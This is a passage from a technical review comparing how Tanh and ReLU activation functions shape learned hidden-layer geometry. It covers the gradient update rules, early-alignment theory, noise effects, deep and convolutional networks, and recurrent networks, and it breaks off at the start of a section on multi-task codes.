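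Noise is a likely cause of the rise. In an N-dimensional input space, a random weight vector of length 1 has a response to a cluster centre of magnitude about 1, and the noise in that response is about as large. If the weight vector points along the centre x₁, its response to x₁ grows to about √N while the noise stays at about 1. ReLU units that specialise in single clusters therefore make the clusters easier to tell apart, including in ways the task doesn't require. A Tanh unit that learns to respond equally to x₁ and x₂ similarly strengthens the label signal relative to the noise, but its response no longer distinguishes the two clusters.

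### How the slope of f weights the inputs

The update rule at the end of the previous section follows from the chain rule. Let w be the unit's input weights and v its readout weight. With a sigmoid output ŷ and cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the summed input of the output unit is ŷ − y. That summed input changes with w·x at the rate v f′(w·x), and w·x changes with w at the rate x. Multiplying the three factors, reversing the sign to go downhill and summing over the inputs gives, up to the learning rate,

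Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,  where εᵢ = v(yᵢ − ŷᵢ).

With y = 1 for the + clusters and y = 0 for the − clusters, a unit with v = +1 has a positive ε for x₁ and x₂ and a negative ε for x₃ and x₄.

In general, the errors depend on every unit in the network, but Alleman and colleagues assume frozen readouts and equally large errors on all four clusters. Under these assumptions, a unit's update depends only on its own weights, and all units with the same readout weight obey the same equation, so one can draw the update as an arrow at each point of weight space.

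They draw these arrows in a plane defined by the between-class axis, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, and a within-class axis. The two possible within-class axes, x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄, capture differences between inputs with the same label. For a unit with a positive readout weight, x₁ − x₂ is the relevant one, because such a unit keeps almost no selectivity for x₃ or x₄.

Take a unit with v = +1 whose responses w·x to the four centres are 0.6, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. It prefers x₁ to x₂, purely by chance. Writing ε for the common size of the errors, the first updates are

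ReLU: Δw = ε x₁

Tanh: Δw = ε (0.71 x₁ + 0.99 x₂ − 0.96 x₃ − 0.79 x₄)

Only x₁ is above the ReLU threshold, so the ReLU unit moves towards x₁ alone. The Tanh unit moves towards both + inputs and away from both − inputs. It moves slightly more towards x₂ than towards x₁, because x₁ puts it on a flatter part of the Tanh curve.

If the centres are exactly orthogonal and have length 1, these updates can be followed to the end of training. Each response uᵢ = w·xᵢ then changes at the rate εᵢf′(uᵢ) and does not affect the other three. For the ReLU unit, u₁ grows steadily and the other responses never move. For the Tanh unit, the equation for a + input integrates to

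u/2 + sinh(2u)/4 = accumulated error + constant.

The left side therefore rises by the same amount for x₁ and x₂, so the difference between its two values stays constant. But the left side grows exponentially with u, so as both values rise, that constant difference corresponds to an ever smaller difference between u₁ and u₂. The table gives the unit's activity once the accumulated error has reached 3.

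| Input | Label | w·x at start | f′ for ReLU | f′ for Tanh | Later activity, ReLU | Later activity, Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | + | 0.6 | 1 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 0.92 |
| x₂ | + | −0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.89 |
| x₃ | − | −0.2 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.90 |
| x₄ | − | −0.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.91 |

The Tanh unit's activity differed by 0.64 between x₁ and x₂ at the start and by 0.03 at the end. The ReLU unit started with a small accidental preference and became a detector for x₁.

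For other nonlinear functions f, the same equation gives the rate of change of the preference u₁ − u₂ as ε(f′(u₁) − f′(u₂)). The slope of a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so among the inputs that a unit's readout weight favours, an existing preference can grow but never shrink. If a function levels off at the top, its slope eventually falls, so the larger response then grows more slowly than the smaller one and the preference shrinks. Among the inputs that the readout weight opposes, a ReLU unit loses its preferences, because training drives those responses to zero and leaves them there.

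For Tanh, the outcome depends on the size of the starting weights, because saturation removes within-class preferences only in units that do not start out saturated. A unit that starts with u₁ = 2 and u₂ = −2 has a slope of only 0.07 at both inputs. The accumulated error must reach 7.8 just to bring u₂ up to zero, and the network may have learned its labels long before that.

### From one unit to the whole layer

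Simulated weight trajectories followed the arrows. In Tanh networks, all units turned towards the between-class axis wherever they started. In ReLU networks, some units did so and others developed strong within-class selectivity.

The ReLU geometry can be calculated when the centres are orthogonal and there is no noise. With random starting weights and no biases, each centre activates a given unit with probability one half. Of the units with v = +1, a quarter therefore start out active for both x₁ and x₂, a quarter for x₁ only, a quarter for x₂ only, and a quarter for neither. Each active response grows at the same rate, while responses to x₃ and x₄ shrink to zero. Units with v = −1 behave the same way with the classes swapped. Once the growth is large compared with the starting responses, the uncentred kernel matrix is proportional to a matrix with 2 on the diagonal, 1 between inputs of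 the same class, and 0 between classes.

| | Random ReLU layer | Trained ReLU layer | Trained Tanh layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alignment | 0.577 | 0.905 | 1 |
| Input alignment | 1 | 0.870 | 0.577 |
| Parallelism score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Balanced dichotomies decodable | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The noise in the actual experiment changes these values, but the table helps interpret the result. Training moves a ReLU layer's representation considerably closer to the labels without collapsing it, because only a third of the units that remain active respond to both clusters of a class, and the rest respond to just one.

 

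Frozen readouts are the least realistic part of this setup, so Alleman and colleagues repeated the experiment with random frozen readouts and with random readouts that trained along with the rest of the network. The geometry developed in essentially the same way in all three cases. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), which presents an exact theory of how abstract representations form, also supports the contrast between saturating and rectifying units. In that theory, abstraction depends much less on the geometry of the targets and much more on the geometry of the inputs in ReLU networks than in networks with sigmoid-like functions.

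### Clipping and shifting the ReLU

Tanh and ReLU differ in two ways, either of which could explain the results. Tanh levels off on both sides, while ReLU levels off only below its threshold. Tanh is also nearly linear around zero, where small initial weights place every response, while ReLU has a kink at zero. If the weights stay close to their initial values, the second difference should matter more.

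Alleman and colleagues separated the two with modified versions of ReLU, which they tested on a larger family of tasks with 32 input clusters:

- **Clipped ReLU**, f(u) = min(max(u, 0), 1), keeps the kink at zero but levels off at 1. Networks with this function reached almost the same target alignment as Tanh networks.
- **Shifted ReLU**, f(u) = max(u + b, 0), moves the kink away from zero and still grows without limit. When the linear part contained zero, target alignment went up, but only modestly.

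The clipped version acted more like Tanh and the shifted version more like ReLU, the opposite of what would happen if behaviour around zero were decisive. Two-sided saturation therefore has the stronger influence. The update rule also explains why the shift had only a modest effect. While all responses stay on the linear part of the activation function, the slopes are equal and the weights move along the between-class axis. Units can begin to specialise only after some inputs fall below the threshold.

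The clipped result does not follow from the noise-free example, however. A clipped unit with responses of 0.6, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 has a slope of 1 at x₁ and 0 at the others. It would move towards x₁ until that response reached 1 and then stop, still ignoring x₂. What changes this is probably the noise, which had variance 1 in these tasks. Individual examples from the second cluster then often land above the threshold, and the average slope over the cluster is what counts. (Noise also adds a term along w itself, which rescales all four responses together.)

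Suppose the noise gives each response a standard deviation of 1. The average slopes at x₁ and x₂ are then 0.73 and 0.46 for ReLU, and 0.38 and 0.32 for the clipped version. Both units' responses to x₂ start to grow, but more slowly than their responses to x₁. Once the responses reach 1.5 and 0.5, the slopes are 0.93 and 0.69 for ReLU, but 0.24 and 0.38 for the clipped version. The clipped unit's response to x₂ now grows faster than its response to x₁, so its preference for x₁ shrinks, while the ReLU unit's preference keeps growing.

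A ceiling also affects the activity directly. Clipping at 1 turns responses of 1.2 and 3 into the same output, so the two inputs look identical in the hidden layer even if the weights still distinguish them. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) studied this direct effect several years earlier, while testing a claim that deep networks first fit their data and then compress information about the inputs. In a network with seven hidden layers and 12-dimensional inputs, a compression phase appeared with tanh but not with ReLU.

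Their simplest model is a single unit with one weight and a normally distributed input. They sort the unit's activity into bins and measure how much information the bin gives about the input. As the weight grows, the information rises and then falls towards 1 bit with Tanh, because nearly all inputs end up in the lowest or highest bin, while with ReLU it keeps rising. This result depends on the bins, since without binning or added noise the activity determines the input exactly and the information is infinite. The decoding results of Alleman and colleagues do not require binning, but they also depend on noise, which limits how small a difference a classifier can use.

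### Early alignment in ReLU networks

A separate line of theory also starts from the fact that a ReLU unit learns only from its active inputs, but arrives at a result that seems to contradict the four-cluster experiment. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer in which both layers train and all weights start out extremely small. At first the output is close to zero, so with squared error and labels of ±1 the error on each input is simply its label. A unit whose active inputs form the set A therefore gets the push

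D = Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the inputs in A.

A rectifying unit's weight vector turns towards D if its readout weight is positive and away from D if it is negative. This rotation can change A, the set of inputs that activate the unit, and therefore D. The vector stops rotating once it points along D, or opposite to D if the readout weight is negative. Maennel and colleagues call these resting directions extremal vectors. There are finitely many of them, and they depend on the training data, not on the number of hidden units.

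Most of this rotation happens before the loss changes noticeably, as in the silent alignment of linear networks. In one demonstration, a network of 200 units was trained to fit five points on a line with target values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. When its starting weights were small, it usually learned to connect neighboring points with straight lines, which needs only a few distinct units. With larger starting weights, it learned a much less regular curve.

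Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved this for starting weights of finite size. The units align while all of them are still small, within a time proportional to ln(1/λ), where λ is the scale of the starting weights. How small λ must be depends on the data but not on the width of the network. The theorem assumes that each readout weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the unit's input weights, which keeps the readout weight's sign from changing, and that the function the units climb has no saddle points. Units inactive on every training input never move and have no effect on the output.

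Tanh units align early too, for a simpler reason. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so the gradient pushes the weights of every small unit in the same direction, Σyᵢxᵢ over all inputs, up to the sign of the unit's readout weight. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) bases its theory on this behaviour near zero, classifying activation functions by their first non-zero derivative there. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) reports that when 1,000 Tanh units learned a one-dimensional function, their weights gathered along two opposite directions, and did so more tightly when the starting weights were smaller. With very small starting weights, behaviour near zero could therefore matter more than it did in the shifted ReLU test.

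### When a ReLU layer collapses as well

In the four-cluster task, the early alignment theory and Alleman and colleagues' account describe the same forces on a ReLU unit's weights, but the early alignment theory can predict a different final geometry. For orthogonal centres of length 1 and a positive readout weight, the resting direction is x₁ + x₂. Tilting towards x₂ would improve a unit that responds only to x₁, but x₂ is below the unit's threshold and so contributes no gradient. Both accounts include such specialised units but differ in how large these units grow.

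With a frozen readout, a unit's response to each active input grows at the same constant rate whether or not the unit is specialised. When both layers train, the input weights and the readout weight amplify each other, so growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to the length of D. That length is √2 for a unit active on both + inputs and 1 for a unit active on one. By the time units active on both reach a size of about 1 and fit the labels, units active on one have reached only about λ^(1 − 1/√2), or λ^0.29. This is 0.51 for λ = 0.1, 0.13 for λ = 0.001 and 0.017 for λ = 10⁻⁶. The layer's target alignment would be about 0.96 for λ = 0.1 and above 0.999 for the two smaller values.

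Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) proved a result of this kind for any number of orthogonal inputs in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*. They assume squared error, a sufficiently small λ, and that each unit's input and readout weights start at equal size. Only units that start active on all inputs with a positive label, or on all inputs with a negative label, grow appreciably. The trained network is then equivalent to one with two hidden units, one for each label sign. With labels of ±1, all inputs in a class produce the same hidden pattern, so the ReLU network's representation collapses completely onto the labels.

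The proof excludes the balanced case, in which the squared labels of the two classes have the same sum, so the four-cluster task falls just outside the theorem. When the sums differ, the network fits one class first and stays near a saddle point before it fits the other. In a demonstration with two inputs and 60 hidden units, gradient descent left the starting region at around iteration 5,000 and this saddle point at around iteration 11,000. Between the two fits, the errors are nearly zero on one class and still at full size on the other, so the equal-error assumption of Alleman and colleagues does not hold.

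This seems to conflict with the check in which trained readouts made no difference. The discrepancy most likely comes from the size of the starting weights, since the exponential advantage of the unspecialised units takes time to build up. The two setups also differ in loss function and noise, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

The number of inputs also matters. For orthogonal inputs and random weights, a unit with a positive readout weight has a 1 in 4 chance of being active on both of two + inputs. With 16 inputs per class, as in a balanced task with 32 clusters, its chance of being active on all 16 is 1 in 65,536. Boursier and colleagues note that the required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They expect a narrower network to still fit its data, but with units pointing in more than two directions. A ReLU layer of ordinary width would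 then keep some of the differences within each class even from tiny starting weights, as Alleman and colleagues found.

When inputs are far from orthogonal, units can change direction as they grow, and they can align so much that the network fails at its task. Boursier and Flammarion give an example with three points at about −1, 0 and 1 on a line and target values of about 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU units are enough to fit these points. From small starting weights, however, all relevant units with positive readout weights align with a single direction and remain active on all three points. The network ends up at the least-squares line, which predicts about 2/3 everywhere, and adding more units does not help. The hidden layer has merged inputs that need different outputs, so few directions in a ReLU layer do not necessarily reflect the labels. For data from a linear model, *Simplicity bias and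 optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves that networks of any width come close to the least-squares solution once the number of samples exceeds roughly d³ log d, where d is the input dimension.

Successful training does not show which of these cases applies. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks that reproduce a linear function exactly. With four or more hidden units, they can do this with every unit's weights at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees from the function's direction. All these solutions have zero loss and zero gradient on every example, so training would not move the network away from any of them. Stochastic gradient descent from small initial weights ends near the solutions whose weights align with the function's direction, so this alignment results from training rather than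 from a requirement of the task.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, can align ReLU units even when their starting weights are large. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) trained ReLU networks on four data points with and without decay. Networks with large starting weights and no decay fitted the data quickly, and their units stayed spread over many directions. With a decay of 0.001, they fitted the data just as quickly, within a few hundred updates, but their units gathered into two main groups of directions much later in training. Networks with small starting weights formed two main groups without decay. A ReLU layer can therefore keep changing its geometry long after the network has fitted the data, so a comparison with Tanh may depend on when training stops.

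## How the effect changes with the inputs, the labels, noise, depth and architecture

The comparison between Tanh and ReLU has so far relied almost entirely on four equidistant clusters with one label. Most tasks are less symmetric, so Alleman and colleagues varied the input layout, the number of labels, the noise and the architecture.

### From XOR to equidistant clusters

Increasing the separability parameter δ from 0 to 1 moves the four cluster centres from the XOR square to the equidistant arrangement, much as raising the + corners and lowering the − corners by a height c did for the linear networks.

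At δ = 0, Tanh and ReLU networks both ended with low target alignment, parallelism score and CCGP. The low parallelism score follows from the geometry alone. On the XOR square x₁ + x₂ = x₃ + x₄, so the summed inputs of any hidden unit satisfy u₁ − u₃ = −(u₂ − u₄). If the activation function f never decreases, as is true of Tanh and ReLU, then f(u₁) − f(u₃) and f(u₂) − f(u₄) cannot both be positive or both be negative. So no unit can contribute positively to the inner product of the two coding directions, and the layer's parallelism score cannot exceed 0. This limit also holds with biases, because a bias shifts all four of a unit's summed inputs equally.

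Above a small threshold in δ, Tanh networks largely discarded the input layout and kept the binary label. In ReLU networks, target alignment rose gradually as δ went from 0 to 1, but clear traces of the input layout remained at every value. The two should therefore differ most just above the threshold, where Tanh networks have already lost most of the input layout and ReLU networks have barely changed.

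The Tanh result resembles the linear baseline, which fails at c = 0 and collapses onto the label for any c above zero. ReLU networks produce the intermediate geometries that a linear network cannot. The weights changed accordingly. At δ = 0 the between-class axis x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ has length zero, and all units in both kinds of network became selective within classes. For any δ above zero, almost all Tanh units turned towards the between-class axis. ReLU units remained mixed, with fewer within-class units at higher δ. (The next section treats a related switch between linear and XOR solutions analytically.)

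### Training noise moves the threshold

Alleman and colleagues then varied the training noise but measured every network's geometry at the same noise level, 1.0. As training noise increased, Tanh networks switched sharply from abstract representations to ones that preserved the input layout. The more separable the label, the more noise it took to cause the switch.

A rough calculation shows why separability and noise trade off. With the lifted square, a network can read the label from a single direction, the third coordinate, which is c or −c. It can also use the square's own layout and check whether the first two coordinates have the same sign. The table gives the error rate of each method when every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise.

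| Height c | Noise (standard deviation) | Errors using the third coordinate | Errors using the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

At low noise, the label direction alone classifies almost every example correctly, so there is little pressure to learn anything else. At c = 0.25 and noise 0.5, it misclassifies nearly a third of the examples, and these errors push units towards the square. Alleman and colleagues similarly explain that noise raises the separability Tanh units need before they can tune reliably to the part of the input that correlates with the label. Below that level, the networks behave much as they do at δ = 0.

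Training noise affected ReLU networks much less. Moderate noise raised their target alignment and lowered their input alignment, while extreme noise lowered the target alignment again. To explain the rise in target alignment, Alleman and colleagues compared each unit's weights before and after training at δ = 1. Without noise, a unit that started with enough within-class selectivity always kept it. With noise, many such units became selective for the label instead, as one would expect if noisy examples from the cluster a unit didn't respond to sometimes land above its threshold. Alleman and colleagues don't explain the drop under extreme noise, but suspect that very noisy inputs push the weights in directions outside the plane tracked in their analysis.

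Tanh layers therefore learn representations whose geometry reflects the labels only on some tasks. A Tanh layer trained on a barely separable label with noisy inputs can have a geometry much like a ReLU layer's.

### Tasks with a chosen alignment

To move beyond four clusters, Alleman and colleagues generated random tasks in which they controlled how well the inputs matched the targets. They used P = 8 or 32 clusters and between 1 and P − 1 binary labels. The procedure runs backwards from the kernel matrices:

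1. Draw k random labels, each splitting the clusters into equal halves. This fixes the target kernel matrix.
2. Draw a random input kernel matrix whose centred alignment with the target kernel has the chosen value.
3. Construct input patterns that have this kernel matrix, and rotate them randomly into the input space.

Many input kernels satisfy the second step. Alleman and colleagues used the one with the highest participation ratio for their main curves, and they also used 12 random lower-dimensional alternatives. The kernels for the main curves lie on a line from the highest-dimensional kernel with zero alignment to the target kernel. With four clusters and one label, this line starts at the XOR square and reaches the equidistant arrangement at an alignment of 0.577, so lifting the square traces the first part of the line.

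How to interpret an input-target alignment value depends on the number of clusters, P. With one label and equidistant clusters, the alignment is 1/√(P − 1), which is 0.378 for 8 clusters and 0.180 for 32, although the label is linearly separable in both cases. A low alignment therefore does not imply that a task needs a nonlinear solution.

Across these tasks, target alignment in the hidden layer always rose more steeply with input-target alignment in Tanh networks than in ReLU networks. This is the broadest evidence for the effect in feedforward networks, because neither the labels nor the input layouts were hand-picked. However, the tasks covered only random clusters with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the sampling method does not draw kernels uniformly.

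The effect of input-target alignment on the parallelism score depended on the number of labels. The score rose with alignment when the targets were low-dimensional and fell when they were high-dimensional. The score can fall even when the network learns its targets. If P − 1 labels are uncorrelated, the target patterns are equidistant and have a parallelism score of 0, so a layer that copies them accurately must lose parallelism.

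*How are linear representations learned?* gives an exact version of this for linear networks and two binary variables, such as shape and colour. Let ν be the variance along the interaction of the two variables (their XOR) divided by the variance along shape. The parallelism score for shape is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). At the end of training, the hidden layer has

ν(hidden) = √( ν(inputs) · ν(targets) ).

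Equidistant inputs have ν = 1. If the targets are shape alone, or shape and colour together, they contain no interaction, so ν(targets) = 0 and the hidden layer becomes perfectly parallel. Adding the interaction as an equally strong third target raises ν(targets) to 1 and lowers the hidden parallelism to 0. When a weak interaction gives ν(targets) = 0.25, the targets have a parallelism score of 0.6, but the inputs lower the hidden layer's score to 0.33. For equidistant inputs, this is another form of the square-root rule for linear networks. In the theory, which assumes that the readout is optimal at every moment, networks with erf, a sigmoid-shaped function like Tanh, approximately follow the linear solution.

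### Two labels, and when CCGP hides the difference

With two labels, ReLU units also specialise because their readout weights determine which inputs they are pushed towards. Alleman and colleagues gave four equidistant clusters, x₁ to x₄, the label pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). They sorted the hidden units into eight groups by whether each of their two frozen readout weights was positive, negative or zero. If a unit's readout weights are both +1, both errors push it towards x₁ and away from x₄. For each of x₂ and x₃, the two errors have opposite signs and cancel.

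In idealised form, a Tanh unit of this kind outputs (1, 0, 0, −1) for the four clusters, and a unit with readout weights +1 and −1 outputs (0, 1, −1, 0). Plotting the two outputs against each other puts the clusters at the corners of a square, which encodes both labels with a parallelism score of 1. A ReLU unit cannot output negative values, so the first unit outputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second (0, 1, 0, 0). Units with the two opposite sign combinations respond to the other two clusters, so each cluster has its own unit. The clusters are then equidistant from each other, and the parallelism score is 0.

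In the trained networks, about half of the ReLU units (those with two non-zero readout weights) became selective mainly for a single cluster, while Tanh layers reflected the targets more closely. With one label, which ReLU units specialise depends on their random input weights. With two labels, it also depends on their random readout weights, so units no longer need a chance initial preference to specialise.

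In the larger family of random tasks, CCGP mostly followed the parallelism score, but in several cases with few labels a large gap in parallelism produced hardly any gap in CCGP. *How are linear representations learned?* contains a formula that helps explain this. For a classifier trained at one value of the other variable and tested at another, the error rate is approximately

Φ( −α · D / 2σ )

where α is the parallelism score, D the distance between the two class means in the test condition, σ the noise along the classifier's direction, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If D/2σ is 4, halving α from 1 to 0.5 raises the error from almost nothing to 2.3%. If D/2σ is 1, the same change raises it from 16% to 31%. CCGP therefore hides a difference in parallelism when the classes are far apart compared with the noise. The formula also centres the test points on their own midpoint, so it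 leaves out the failure in which the coding directions are parallel but the boundary is in the wrong place.

### Five and ten layers, and convolutional networks

A single hidden layer cannot produce target-aligned representations when the labels are not linearly separable in the input. Alleman and colleagues therefore trained networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers on two such tasks, each with 32 clusters, five labels and zero input-target alignment. In the harder task, the inputs had five dimensions, and each label depended on a combination of all five, such as whether an even number of them were "on". In the easier task, the inputs had 27 dimensions, and a label depended on combinations of two.

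Target alignment rose and input alignment fell from layer to layer. In the final hidden layer, Tanh networks were more target-aligned than ReLU networks, especially on the harder task. The effect therefore also holds when several layers build the label geometry together. However, the test covers only one choice of P and k at a single input-target alignment, and it includes no equivalent of the weight-trajectory analysis. How alignment changed across layers also differed between the two tasks, and Alleman and colleagues left that difference for future work.

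*How are linear representations learned?* shows theoretically that abstraction improves with depth in the linear networks it studies. It also proves that applying erf or ReLU makes the activations less abstract than the summed inputs that produced them. A comparison between networks can therefore depend on which layer one records and whether one records before or after the nonlinearity.

Alleman and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two image datasets with ten classes each. One was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the other was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. They paired up the classes to make five labels and treated the two classes behind each label as two clusters, so that they could compute parallelism and CCGP. The dependence on the activation function was qualitatively the same in every combination of network and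 dataset, though its size varied. They plot only the CIFAR-10 results.

This is good evidence about the direction of the effect on natural images, but the grouping limits what it shows about the effect's size. If a layer kept all ten class averages equidistant and ignored the grouping, its target alignment on those averages would already be √(4/9) = 0.67, which leaves a fairly narrow range for the activation function to act on. The structure within each label is also unusually simple, because each label covers exactly two arbitrarily paired classes. Measuring only at the end of training may hide earlier changes. In *How are linear representations learned?*, the parallelism score of a deep convolutional network trained on images of coloured 3D shapes rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below 1.

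There are few direct replications. *How are linear representations learned?* gives theoretical support for the difference between Tanh and ReLU networks but does not repeat the experiments with independent code and tasks.

### Where the inputs lie changes how selective ReLU units become

Equidistant clusters are one extreme of input geometry, and a ReLU unit can easily respond to just one of them. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) studied how much this depends on the layout of the data. They trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on two sets of 50-dimensional inputs, one spread uniformly over a sphere and the other lying on a union of 20 lines. The labels contained random noise of variance 1. For each unit, they recorded the fraction of the training data that activated it.

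On the sphere, most units fired on less than 10% of the data, while on the lines, many fired on 10 to 40%. The network trained on the sphere also memorised essentially all the noise. Its error on the training inputs, measured against the noise-free labels, was 1.02, compared with 0.07 for the lines.

A ReLU unit with a bias fires on one side of a flat boundary, which explains much of this. When inputs lie on a sphere, a boundary can separate any one of them from all the rest, because every point on a sphere is an extreme point. But a boundary that crosses a line can only divide it in two, so the unit cannot fire only on a short stretch in the middle.

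Training dynamics add to the contrast. Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply, and Liang and colleagues show that this limits the total weight of the units. Each unit counts towards the limit in proportion to a factor that includes the square of its firing rate. Based on the squared rate alone, a unit that fires on 5% of the data counts 36 times less than one that fires on 30%. Rarely active units can therefore have large weights, and the trained networks on the sphere had many such units.

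High-dimensional random cluster centres, like those in the four-cluster task, lie close to a sphere, which may partly explain why ReLU units specialise so strongly there. On data made of a few lines, ReLU units would probably share more inputs, and the layer would separate individual inputs less. We don't know whether this would bring ReLU geometry closer to Tanh geometry, because Liang and colleagues trained only ReLU networks and measured firing rates, not alignment.

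### A circle on which activation functions agree

A small feedforward example in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) seems to contradict the whole effect. Networks with three hidden units learn to label points on a circle, with +1 for the upper half and −1 for the lower half. Pellegrino and Chadwick measured how far the hidden pattern moves when the input angle changes slightly, a quantity known as the pullback metric. It differed between activation functions before training but was consistent across them afterward, with the representation stretched around the two points where the label changes. They suggest that the networks share a computational mechanism.

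The two studies differ in task, measure and training, and neither tests the other's setup. The task alone, however, is enough to predict agreement. Opposite points on the circle, x and −x, have opposite labels, and a ReLU unit without a bias fires on exactly one of them. If it fires on x, the pair pushes its weights along yx, where y is the label of x. If it fires on −x, the push is (−y)(−x), which is also yx. When the errors are equally large, the total push therefore points along the label axis, whichever points the unit currently fires on. The unit learns in the same direction as a linear unit, at half the speed, and never specialises. Equidistant clusters contain no such opposite pairs. The units of Pellegrino and Chadwick do have biases, initially between −1/2 and 1/2, so this argument holds only approximately for their network.

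Even a linear network produces the same kind of stretching. If a layer keeps only the vertical coordinate, a·sin θ, its hidden pattern changes with θ at a rate of a|cos θ|, which is highest where the label changes and zero at the top and bottom of the circle. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* supports this reading with a related task in which a linear network has to compute a logical AND from the sines and cosines of input angles. Only the weights for the task-relevant sines change during training, and this alone gives the hidden layer a task-specific geometry.

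The choice of measure also matters in principle, because the metric describes local stretching but does not capture how distant parts of the representation lie relative to each other. Suppose one ReLU unit outputs a·sin θ on the upper half of the circle and another outputs −a·sin θ on the lower half. The speed is a|cos θ| everywhere, as in the linear layer, but the two halves now lie at right angles, and the distance between top and bottom is 1.41a instead of 2a. Centred target alignment would also barely distinguish the two layers, at 0.81 for the linear one and 0.80 for the ReLU pair, because they differ little in this task.

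Training all the weights, as Pellegrino and Chadwick did, is a less likely explanation, because Alleman and colleagues found that training the readout made no qualitative difference to their result. The strong noise on the circle, with variance 1 in each coordinate at a radius of 1, may also have contributed, since moderate noise makes ReLU layers more label-aligned. The most informative follow-up would be to rotate or shift the inputs so that opposite points no longer cancel, and see whether the activation functions then give different results. Shifting the circle away from the origin, with no biases, would be enough.

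### Recurrent networks group the functions differently

In a recurrent network, the hidden units feed back into themselves, so their activity follows a path over time. Simple tasks can hide differences between these networks too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that on many neuroscience-style tasks, different recurrent networks converge on effectively the same minimal solution. Performance is also a poor guide to internal geometry. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026), all 64 possible wirings of three-neuron networks had to learn the 256 Boolean functions of three bits. The results with ReLU and sigmoid units agreed in 99.4% of cases, but this doesn't show whether their internal geometry was also similar.

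In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained networks of 100 units with ReLU, sigmoid or Tanh activations on three tasks. They trained 100 networks per architecture and compared the geometry of the learned representations in the 50 best of each. They also trained versions in which every unit was either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as in the cortex, but this constraint mattered less than the activation function.

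In the main task, the network receives two noisy signals, called motion and colour, and a cue indicating which one to judge. The final states of ReLU and sigmoid networks retained only a weak trace of the irrelevant signal. Tanh networks suppressed it less, and their final states spread almost evenly over a sheet.

This fits badly with the idea that two-sided saturation makes a layer discard information that isn't needed to predict the label. A sigmoid saturates on both sides, and the one Tolmachev and Engel used is a shifted and rescaled Tanh: sigmoid(7.5u) = (1 + tanh(3.75u))/2. Saturation therefore cannot explain the difference between the two groups in this experiment.

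The remaining differences are the range of the output and where zero lies within it. Sigmoid and ReLU outputs are never negative. The training also penalised large activity and forced the input and output weights to be non-negative, so a network could not freely compensate for a shift in its units' outputs. The penalty pulls a Tanh unit towards the steepest part of its curve and a sigmoid unit towards its flat lower end, where it behaves much like a ReLU unit below threshold. This could plausibly explain the grouping, though Tolmachev and Engel did not isolate its effect.

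The networks solved the task in different ways depending on their activation function. For each of the ten best networks of every architecture, a much smaller fitted circuit reproduced most of the network's activity and its choices. In the circuits for ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibits the units that carry the irrelevant signal. In the Tanh circuits, the cue drives those units so far into saturation that further input cannot change them. When the irrelevant signal was stronger than anything in training, it biased the choices of the full ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the Tanh networks, as the two mechanisms predict.

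Before training, random networks with different activation functions already differed in their paths of activity and their units' selectivity, and training amplified these differences. The final states were largely indistinguishable in random networks, so their differences came from training. How the activation functions grouped also depended on the task. In the other two tasks, one requiring a go/no-go decision and the other the recall of a number, sigmoid networks were often as different from ReLU networks as from Tanh networks.

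Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict with the feedforward results. A network that must judge motion on some trials and colour on others has to keep both signals available, whereas a network trained on one fixed label can discard differences within a class. The two lines of work agree better on specialisation. Tolmachev and Engel cite earlier studies in which ReLU networks trained on many tasks formed groups of units that each served a few tasks, while Tanh units responded more broadly and formed noticeably fewer groups.

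## Learning several tasks or contexts: shared and separate features

In most of the experiments so far, every input had one correct answer. When a network must judge motion on some trials and colour on others, the correct answer to the same input depends on the context. The network can use separate hidden units for each context or share units across contexts, and trained networks do both. Other studies report that training on many tasks makes the hidden layer represent the variables behind the inputs in a simple, abstract form. Much of the apparent disagreement between these results arises because they come from different tasks, inputs and starting weights.

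### Mixed, abstract and modular codes

Mixed selectivity describes single units, abstraction describes how activity patterns are arranged, and modularity describes how units group. To assess modularity, Ostojic and Fusi place each unit in a selectivity space with one axis per task variable. Units that mix the variables at random form a single round cloud, while units that each respond to one variable form clusters on the axes. Between these extremes, units can form several clusters, each with its own mixture of variables.

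Suppose a network receives a stimulus s and a context c, each either 1 or −1. It has to report s when c = 1 and −s when c = −1, so the correct output is the product s·c, which is XOR again. The table shows four codes with two units each.

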